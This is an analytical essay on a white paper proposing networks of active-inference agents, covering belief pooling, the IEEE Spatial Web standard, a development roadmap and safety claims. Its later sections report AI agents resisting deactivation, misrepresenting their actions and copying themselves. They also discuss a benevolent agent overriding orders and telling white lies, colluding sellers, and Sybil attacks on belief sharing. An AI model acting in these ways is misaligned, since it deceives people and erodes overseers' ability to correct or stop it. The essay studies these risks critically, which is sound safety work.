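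### An elephant in the dark

In the paper's example, a person alone in a dark room feels a tail, then some legs, then a trunk, and concludes that there is an elephant. Six people around the room could reach that conclusion much faster by telling one another what they feel, provided that they all have the concept of a trunk and a word for it.

Suppose the odds that the object is an elephant start at 1 to 1, and each of six people reports evidence that doubles them. If the six pieces of evidence are independent, the odds rise to 64 to 1, or 98.5%. But if all six people touched the same leg and their reports repeat one observation, the odds should double only once, to 2 to 1, or 67%. The six messages can contain the same probabilities in both cases, so the listener can't tell from the probabilities alone which answer is right.

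One alternative is to average. *Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems*, a 2025 paper on wireless networks, has agents combine their beliefs by a geometric mean. That fixes the case of the single leg but wastes independent evidence:

| What the six people touched | Multiplying the reports | Geometric mean | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six different parts | 64 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 64 to 1 |
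| The same leg | 64 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

The address on each message would help here, since a listener could see that all six reports came from the same spot. It helps less when a report is based on what someone else said. If Ana tells Ben about the leg, and Ben then reports being fairly sure of an elephant, the message correctly gives Ben as its source, but the evidence is still Ana's. The listener needs a record of which observations went into each belief, and the white paper doesn't list one among the contents of a message.

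### What the simulations found

Friston, Parr and colleagues (2024), in *Federated inference and belief sharing*, simulated three lookouts sitting back to back and watching for a visitor that could be in any of nine locations. Each lookout saw about a third of the horizon and broadcast its probabilities to the others. In the run they illustrate, the visitor circles the group for eight time steps. The third lookout knew where the visitor was by step three, but with communication switched off it was unsure until step five, when it saw the visitor itself. The first lookout, which had seen the visitor from the start, did slightly worse at one step because of what it heard.

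The team also started three agents without a common vocabulary, and their signals for the nine locations became nearly identical within about 128 episodes. In another experiment, a novice that couldn't interpret what it saw learned to do so in about 64 episodes while listening to experienced lookouts. Without hearing them, it still hadn't learned after 512 episodes. These experiments demonstrate the mechanism well, but they take place in a tiny world where every agent starts with the same list of possible locations.

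The lookouts don't hear themselves, so they don't directly count their own beliefs twice. But they can still hear those beliefs come back from someone else. In *Belief sharing*, Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues (2024) gave two agents the same slight hunch that an object was in one of two places, and prevented them from gathering more evidence. The hunch still grew stronger as the agents exchanged beliefs. For example, if both agents start with odds of 2 to 1 and multiply their odds by each other's at each exchange, they go to 4 to 1, then 16 to 1, then 256 to 1.

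In another run, four agents started out convinced of the wrong location. Each eventually went there and didn't find the object, but couldn't rule the location out because the beliefs it received from the others outweighed what it saw.

Çatal and colleagues propose that agents share only the likelihood of the latest observation, not the prior. Both problems disappeared with this change. In a search task covering every combination of starting positions and object locations, agents sharing only likelihoods found the object about as often as agents sharing full beliefs, and both did better than agents that didn't communicate. But the change doesn't solve the case of the single leg, because the receiver still treats each report as an independent observation. Six reports about one leg would still come to 64 to 1.

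Letting agents choose whom to listen to adds another difficulty. In *Epistemic Communities under Active Inference*, Albarracin, Demekas and colleagues (2022) simulated groups of 15 agents that posted in support of one of two opposing ideas and chose whose posts to read. They gave the agents a confirmation bias, a belief that like-minded neighbours are more informative. They varied the strength of this bias and the chance that any two agents were linked (from 20% to 80%), and ran each combination 100 times.

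Sparse networks tended to split into opposing camps at every level of bias. Denser networks split less often, but a strong bias could still divide most of them. Splits were more common when agents had a habit of returning to the same neighbours. The agents' only evidence was one another's posts, so the simulation measures agreement, not accuracy.

Still, the result is awkward for the proposed network. An agent looking for the most informative message has to judge informativeness by its own model, and in this simulation that search led agents to others who agreed with them. The white paper also favours sparse connections, which divided the group in this simulation. It mentions echo chambers in a footnote. Removing the bias might not be enough, either. *Large networks of rational agents form persistent echo chambers* (Madsen, Bailey and Pilditch, 2018) found that echo chambers can form even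 among agents that make no reasoning errors, and that larger networks encourage them.

### The Spatial Web standard

The practical first step in the white paper is a common protocol for such messages, which a working group was then developing as IEEE P2874. (The IEEE is a professional body that publishes engineering standards, including those behind Wi-Fi.) Its main parts are the Hyperspace Modeling Language and the Hyperspace Transaction Protocol. According to StandICT.eu, a European project that follows standards, P2874 covers four things:

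- data about objects, such as their position, temperature and motion
- a common vocabulary for objects, relations and actions
- credentials that control who may read or change data and use devices
- contracts that people can read and machines can carry out

A delivery robot could use these to identify a door, prove that it may open it, and complete the agreed delivery.

The IEEE's board approved the standard on 28 May 2025, and IEEE (2025) lists it as 2874-2025. The Spatial Web Foundation (2025), which supplied the base document, says the standard took five years to develop. Gabriel René, the white paper's last author, chairs the working group. IEEE classes the standard as active and lists no further projects under way in the group.

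VERSES's *Spatial Web Standards Approval* compares the standard with Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. Those matter because manufacturers put them into billions of devices, which approval alone doesn't bring about. The four items also don't include a rule for combining beliefs, so two agents could follow the standard perfectly and still count the same leg twice.

### The roadmap

The white paper ends with stages of development and a timeframe for each:

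| Stage | What it means | Timeframe |
|---|---|---|
| S0, systemic | The AI of 2022, which maps inputs to outputs to optimise a set objective | Already reached |
| S1, sentient | Updates beliefs, and seeks both information and preferred outcomes | 6 months |
| S2, sophisticated | Plans by asking what it will believe after acting | 1 year |
| S3, sympathetic | Takes the perspective of users and other AI systems, and has a minimal sense of self | 2 years |
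| S4, shared | The collective that emerges when S3 systems work with one another and with people | 8 years |

The authors use "sentient" to mean responsive to sensory impressions, not conscious. They equate S2 with what is usually called artificial general intelligence, and S4 roughly with superintelligence. Counting from December 2022, general intelligence was due at the end of 2023 and superintelligence at the end of 2030. Counting from the revised text of January 2024 adds about a year. The forecasts are hard to score because the authors don't specify whether a timeframe means a working demonstration or widespread use.

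AXIOM fits much of the description of S1, although in most games it scored better without information gain. The proposal already described S2 as established in theory and in small demonstrations. But its table defines S2 by how a system plans, and a small program can plan this way without being able to do most of what people can do, so calling S2 general intelligence is a large leap.

*Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) continued the work towards S3 with a framework for cooperation between agents. Simulations with three to fifteen artificial agents are far from S4, a worldwide network that includes people. VERSES gave up its AI research more than four years before the end of the longest timeframe.

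### Can natural language do the job?

*Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* expresses doubt that English, or any natural language, can serve as a shared language for people and machines without modification. AI agents trained to write prompts for language models often produce strings that look like nonsense to people. The paper says this suggests that language models don't use English as people do. One alternative it considers is for machines to exchange vectors, the lists of numbers that neural networks compute with internally.

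Natural language has turned out to be good enough for many purposes. Teams of language-model agents in 2026 mostly coordinate through ordinary text. One agent writes instructions in English, others send back written reports, and they share notes, code and structured data that people can also read. The models may well process English differently from people, but they can still use it to divide up work.

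The doubt is more convincing when it comes to weighing evidence. If an agent reports that a bug is "probably" in the payment code, the word gives no exact odds, and the agent may not mention that it got the idea from another agent's notes. Six such reports can all rest on one log file. Agents can state probabilities and list their sources in plain English, but they can also leave them out. A message format like the one proposed could require both.

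## Would such ecosystems make AI safer?

Most of the white paper's safety claims are in its fifth chapter, an ethics discussion of about two pages. The paper has twenty authors, and Tschantz does not appear to have made a separate statement on AI risk. Friston and colleagues call their network a "responsible and desirable path" for AI.

They argue that such ecosystems would make AI safer for four reasons: people could inspect the agents' models, agents that represent their own uncertainty would act carefully, agents that can take another's perspective would cooperate, and a network that depends on diverse knowledge would have to protect the people who supply it.

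### Can people inspect the models?

The white paper describes most current AI systems as black boxes. An active inference agent would instead have explicit variables for things like the position of an object, so an auditor could look up what the agent believed when it acted.

AXIOM is a good test case because its model is readable. It describes each object with ten numbers: two for position, two for velocity, three for colour, two for size, and one for how long the object has been out of sight. In the game Impact, the researchers plotted where the agent expected to lose a point, and it was at the bottom of the screen, where the player misses the ball. With a neural network, they would first have had to work out which pattern of activity represented the ball.

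But AXIOM's designers chose what those ten numbers mean. They hope a later version will learn its own variables, which would come without labels. A bank's model might form a cluster that combines age, address and time of day but matches no familiar concept. An auditor could read the probabilities exactly and still not know what the cluster represents. AXIOM is also tiny, and each trained model covers one simple game.

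In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) set out a plan for agents that learn their own interpretable models. They prefer to model complicated motion with many simple linear pieces, because neural networks would probably be harder to interpret. But they also suggest using neural networks to speed up inference, much as Tschantz's hybrid predictive coding does. The fast guesses would then come from an opaque part of the system, though the explicit model could still check them.

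Neural networks have become somewhat less opaque. Researchers can identify some of a large language model's internal features and change its behaviour by strengthening or weakening them. But they can still recover only part of the computation, and a model's stated reasoning may not match what drives its actions. Explicit models are easier to understand on small tasks where people chose the variables, but nobody has shown that this holds for a system with the range of a large language model.

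Readable models could also help people find bias. Suppose a lender's model gives a lower chance of repayment to people from one neighbourhood. An auditor can detect this in any system by changing only the address, but with an explicit model the auditor can also see which hidden variable carries the effect. Friston and colleagues concede that discriminatory data will produce unfair systems whatever the technology, and that narrowly technical means can't solve the problem.

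### Does uncertainty make an agent careful?

The agents proposed in the white paper would measure their uncertainty and act to reduce it. Da Costa and colleagues go further and argue that this makes them cautious. A plan's score is the sum of its risk, the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it prefers, and its ambiguity, how unclear the agent's observations would be. Risk rises steeply if a plan is likely to lead to an outcome that has almost no probability under the agent's preferences. In a new situation, the agent should also gather information first, like an assistant that asks what a user means before starting work.

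How cautious the agent is depends on the numbers its designer picks. Suppose a delivery robot's prior preferences are 0.9 for arriving on time, 0.1 for arriving late, and one in a million for injuring someone. The slow route always makes it late, which gives a risk of 2.3 nats. The fast route gets it there on time unless it injures someone. If the robot picks the route with the lower risk, it takes the fast one whenever it puts the chance of an injury below about 20%. Because the score uses logarithms, even a preference of one in a million gives a penalty of only 13.8 nats, six times the penalty for being late. The designer could choose a much smaller number, just as the designer of an ordinary reward-seeking robot could choose a bigger penalty.

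The robot also relies on its own estimate of the danger. If it believes the chance of an injury is 1% when it is really 30%, it takes the fast route, and the mistake doesn't show up in the score. And it can't be unsure about a possibility that its model leaves out, such as a child behind a parked van.

Seeking information can itself be dangerous, as AXIOM's collisions showed. An agent in a factory might learn most about a valve by closing it. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) found a related problem in the risk term, which is supposed to make agents cautious. Agents without intermediate goals came to rate some failing plans above plans that solved the task. They had rarely tried the failing plans, so their predictions about them were vague, which lowered the risk score. The risk term was therefore drawing agents towards what they knew least about, though another part of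 the calculation partly offset this.

A designer can respond by giving information gain less weight, as AXIOM's designers did, or by adding strong preferences against dangerous experiments. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a more drastic solution, a "Scientist AI" that represents uncertainty explicitly but has no agency. That would remove the incentive for risky experiments, but the white paper's network is supposed to consist of agents.

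### Sympathetic intelligence

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values and intentions. The white paper treats it as part of what it calls sympathetic intelligence, the ability of agents to share parts of their generative models, take one another's perspective, and understand the world similarly enough to coordinate. This would help prevent misunderstandings. For example, a household robot that knows its owner can't see the top shelf wouldn't put the medicine there.

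But agents can agree about every fact and still want different things. Suppose one AI agent is selling a car for its owner and another is buying it for a customer. Both know that the seller would accept £6,000 and the buyer would pay £9,000, but the seller still wants the highest price in that range and the buyer wants the lowest. If the seller's agent knows the buyer's limit but the buyer's agent doesn't know the seller's, the seller's agent can hold out for nearly £9,000, so its better understanding of the buyer costs the buyer money.

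Da Costa and colleagues accept this point. They write that empathy alone doesn't guarantee benevolence, and that a hostile agent could use a good model of someone to manipulate or deceive them. Predators often have excellent models of their prey, and the white paper likewise warns against arrangements that resemble predators and prey.

Da Costa and colleagues therefore want to add benevolence explicitly. They define a person's well-being as the log evidence for that person's generative model, and harm as the negative of well-being. A machine would then prefer outcomes in which people suffer little harm. To do this, it would have to infer models that differ from its own, a capability they say nobody has developed yet.

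A more basic problem with the definition is that what people expect can differ from what they want, as Byrnes (2023) objects in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*. For example, a patient who has been in pain most nights may put the chance of another bad night at 0.9. A machine that uses this forecast to measure harm would count a bad night as 0.1 nats of harm and a comfortable one as 2.3.

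Using the patient's preferences instead of their forecasts, as a defender might suggest, would be difficult because the machine has to infer both from what the patient does. Someone who leaves home without an umbrella may not mind getting wet, or may expect a dry day. In the discussion under Byrnes's post, a defender of the free energy principle uses this kind of ambiguity to argue against reinforcement learning, since a wrong prediction about an agent could come from a mistake about its beliefs or its rewards. The same ambiguity would affect a sympathetic machine's inferences about people.

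Even an agent that got people's preferences right might override what they tell it. Da Costa and colleagues note that their benevolent agent would do what makes people better off even against explicit orders, and might tell white lies. They suggest limiting what such agents can do until they understand people well enough.

Another possible solution is for agents to share preferences as well as beliefs. Some simulations suggest that populations may settle on one generative model with one set of goals, perhaps over evolutionary timescales. That would remove the conflict over the car, but also much of the diversity that the white paper defends.

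### Does needing diversity protect people?

Friston and colleagues argue that their network must protect individuality "for architectural reasons". Each person has had a different life and knows things that nobody else does, so a network of identical members, like an ant colony of replaceable workers, would lose most of that knowledge. This gives whoever runs the network a reason not to make everyone think alike.

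It gives them much less reason to protect any particular person. In the elephant example, losing one of the six people, for whatever reason, lowers the network's confidence only from 98.5% to 97%. In a network of millions, the loss of any one person would usually matter even less. Someone whose knowledge duplicates another person's would add nothing, whereas rights protect people whether or not they are useful.

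Jan Kulveit, who leads a group in Prague that studies systems of people and AIs, takes this problem further in an interview with Filan (2024), *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. Kulveit thinks that companies and states treat people well partly because they need people to do their thinking. If they move that thinking to machines, people lose bargaining power and may be treated less well. He compares this to countries that live off oil or diamonds, which tend to be less democratic because the state depends less on its citizens. Filan pointed to Norway and Australia as exceptions, and Kulveit replied that countries with good institutions before the wealth arrives may turn out differently.

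Kulveit's other example is a cult. Its members approve of what they are doing, and their goals match the group's, so by most formal measures they are aligned with it. Yet they have lost some of their ability to act for themselves. A good family, by contrast, can make its members more capable. Kulveit thinks researchers lack the mathematics to describe this difference, though active inference may be a good place to start. The white paper's measures of shared beliefs and predictability couldn't distinguish such a family from a cult.

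### Who sets the preferences?

Evolution sets the most basic preferences in animals. In Kulveit's example, the brain keeps a fixed expectation of body temperature and acts to make it true. People learn more complicated goals, such as wearing a jacket outdoors, from experience. In a machine, the designer has to set the basic preferences. The white paper has no procedure for deciding whose preferences go into an agent, or what happens when users, companies and governments disagree. In one version of their proposal, Da Costa and colleagues would give each person's harm equal and independent weight, and they concede that this is an ethical and social choice.

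Byrnes also worries that putting desires and beliefs into one framework may encourage wishful thinking. For example, if the 0.99 probability that the commuter assigns to arriving dry influences the weather forecast, the commuter may leave the umbrella at home. The agent that Tschantz and colleagues built in 2020 avoids this by keeping the predicted future and the preferred future in separate distributions. Byrnes would say that engineers can describe such an agent more simply as a reinforcement learner with a reward function. In that case, any gain in safety has to come from the particular algorithm, not from the vocabulary of active inference. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* calls the objections invalid or weak, although its author also expects active inference to fail as a general theory of agency while remaining useful, like Newtonian mechanics.

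The defender in the discussion under Byrnes's post has a more practical suggestion, which uses the free energy of the expected future. Researchers would record what people do in some area and what results, then train an agent to match both. They could then ask for somewhat better outcomes while keeping the range of actions the same. An agent told to end hunger would not kill the hungry, because people in the data don't behave that way. Byrnes likes the aim but thinks it would be hard to achieve. Much of what people do, such as thinking up ideas, leaves nothing to record, and new research has to go beyond past behaviour. The agent would also copy people's bad habits.

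### Would an agent try to preserve itself?

The white paper describes self-evidencing as producing observations that are consistent with an agent's own "continued existence". This is a description of how a lasting thing behaves, and it doesn't imply that a machine would have a survival instinct or refuse to be switched off. The same description applies to rocks, which have no motives. In *The Physics of ‘As If’*, Friston points out that papers on the free energy principle are full of phrases like "as if" and "appears to".

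A motive for resisting shutdown is more likely to come from the prior preferences. Suppose a robot assigns 0.9 to delivering its parcel and 0.1 to failing. If it lets someone switch it off on the way, it incurs 2.3 nats of surprise, but if it ignores the switch and delivers the parcel, it incurs only 0.1. The designer can add a preference of 0.999 for obeying the switch, so that disobeying adds 6.9 nats. The robot now obeys, unless it can disable the switch before anyone presses it, because it can then deliver the parcel without disobeying an order.

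The same problem arises with any agent that pursues goals. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, describes adversarial tests by Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research in which AI agents resisted deactivation, misrepresented their actions, and sometimes tried to copy themselves to other machines. Chin attributes this behaviour to goals combined with tools and awareness of the situation. *SurvAIval* (2026), a set of tests for such behaviour, likewise traces the incentive for self-preservation to the agent's objective. It identifies self-preservation from an agent's actions, regardless of the reason the agent gives.

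Active inference doesn't remove this incentive, and some plans for it could strengthen it. Da Costa and colleagues expect that a robot built to prevent harm to people might learn to protect itself, because it can't help anyone once it is gone. They want the robot to stop protecting itself whenever doing so would harm people, but it would use its own model to judge when that is the case.

### Many agents at once

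A network of safe agents could still be dangerous. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind agree with the white paper that general intelligence may first appear in a network of less capable agents. One agent might find company filings, another extract the figures, and a third analyse them, together producing a report that none could write alone. But the researchers treat this prospect as a safety problem, because developers can test a single model before release, whereas a network may become generally capable without anyone noticing. They also warn that common communication standards could make networks grow faster than the safeguards, and creating such a standard is the white paper's first practical step.

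People could take part in the network, as the white paper proposes, and still have little say in what it does. Tomašev and colleagues, for example, describe a network that sets its own objectives and uses people only for specialised or physical tasks.

Agents sometimes cooperate in ways that harm others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) divides multi-agent failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and cites pricing algorithms at German petrol stations as an example of collusion. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested for collusion in a simulated market with three agents. It appeared once with basic prompts, three times when the agents had personas that sought long-term benefits, and never in five runs with strategic guidance. These numbers are too small to give a reliable rate, but they show that changing the instructions may be enough to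 affect whether agents collude. Sellers that understand one another perfectly are sympathetic in the white paper's sense, but they may use that understanding to raise prices for their customers.

An attacker could also exploit the way agents pool beliefs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many independent agents. In a belief-sharing network, the attacker could send the same false report a thousand times, and other agents could mistake it for a thousand separate observations. The credentials in the Spatial Web standard would help only if someone checks that different identities belong to different parties.

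Friston and colleagues suggest that their network could monitor itself, somewhat as a brain does, and recognise that this raises the question of who holds power over it. They ask for protection against abuses of power and expect that new social policies, ethical norms and government regulation will be necessary, but don't work out what these should be.

Tomašev and colleagues propose more specific safeguards. They would separate agent markets from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure, and have people check outputs before they affect the outside world. They would also add safety requirements for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, and regulation, because they assume any one safeguard may fail. These controls would slow the network down, whereas the hope in the white paper is for agents that "interact frictionlessly in real time".
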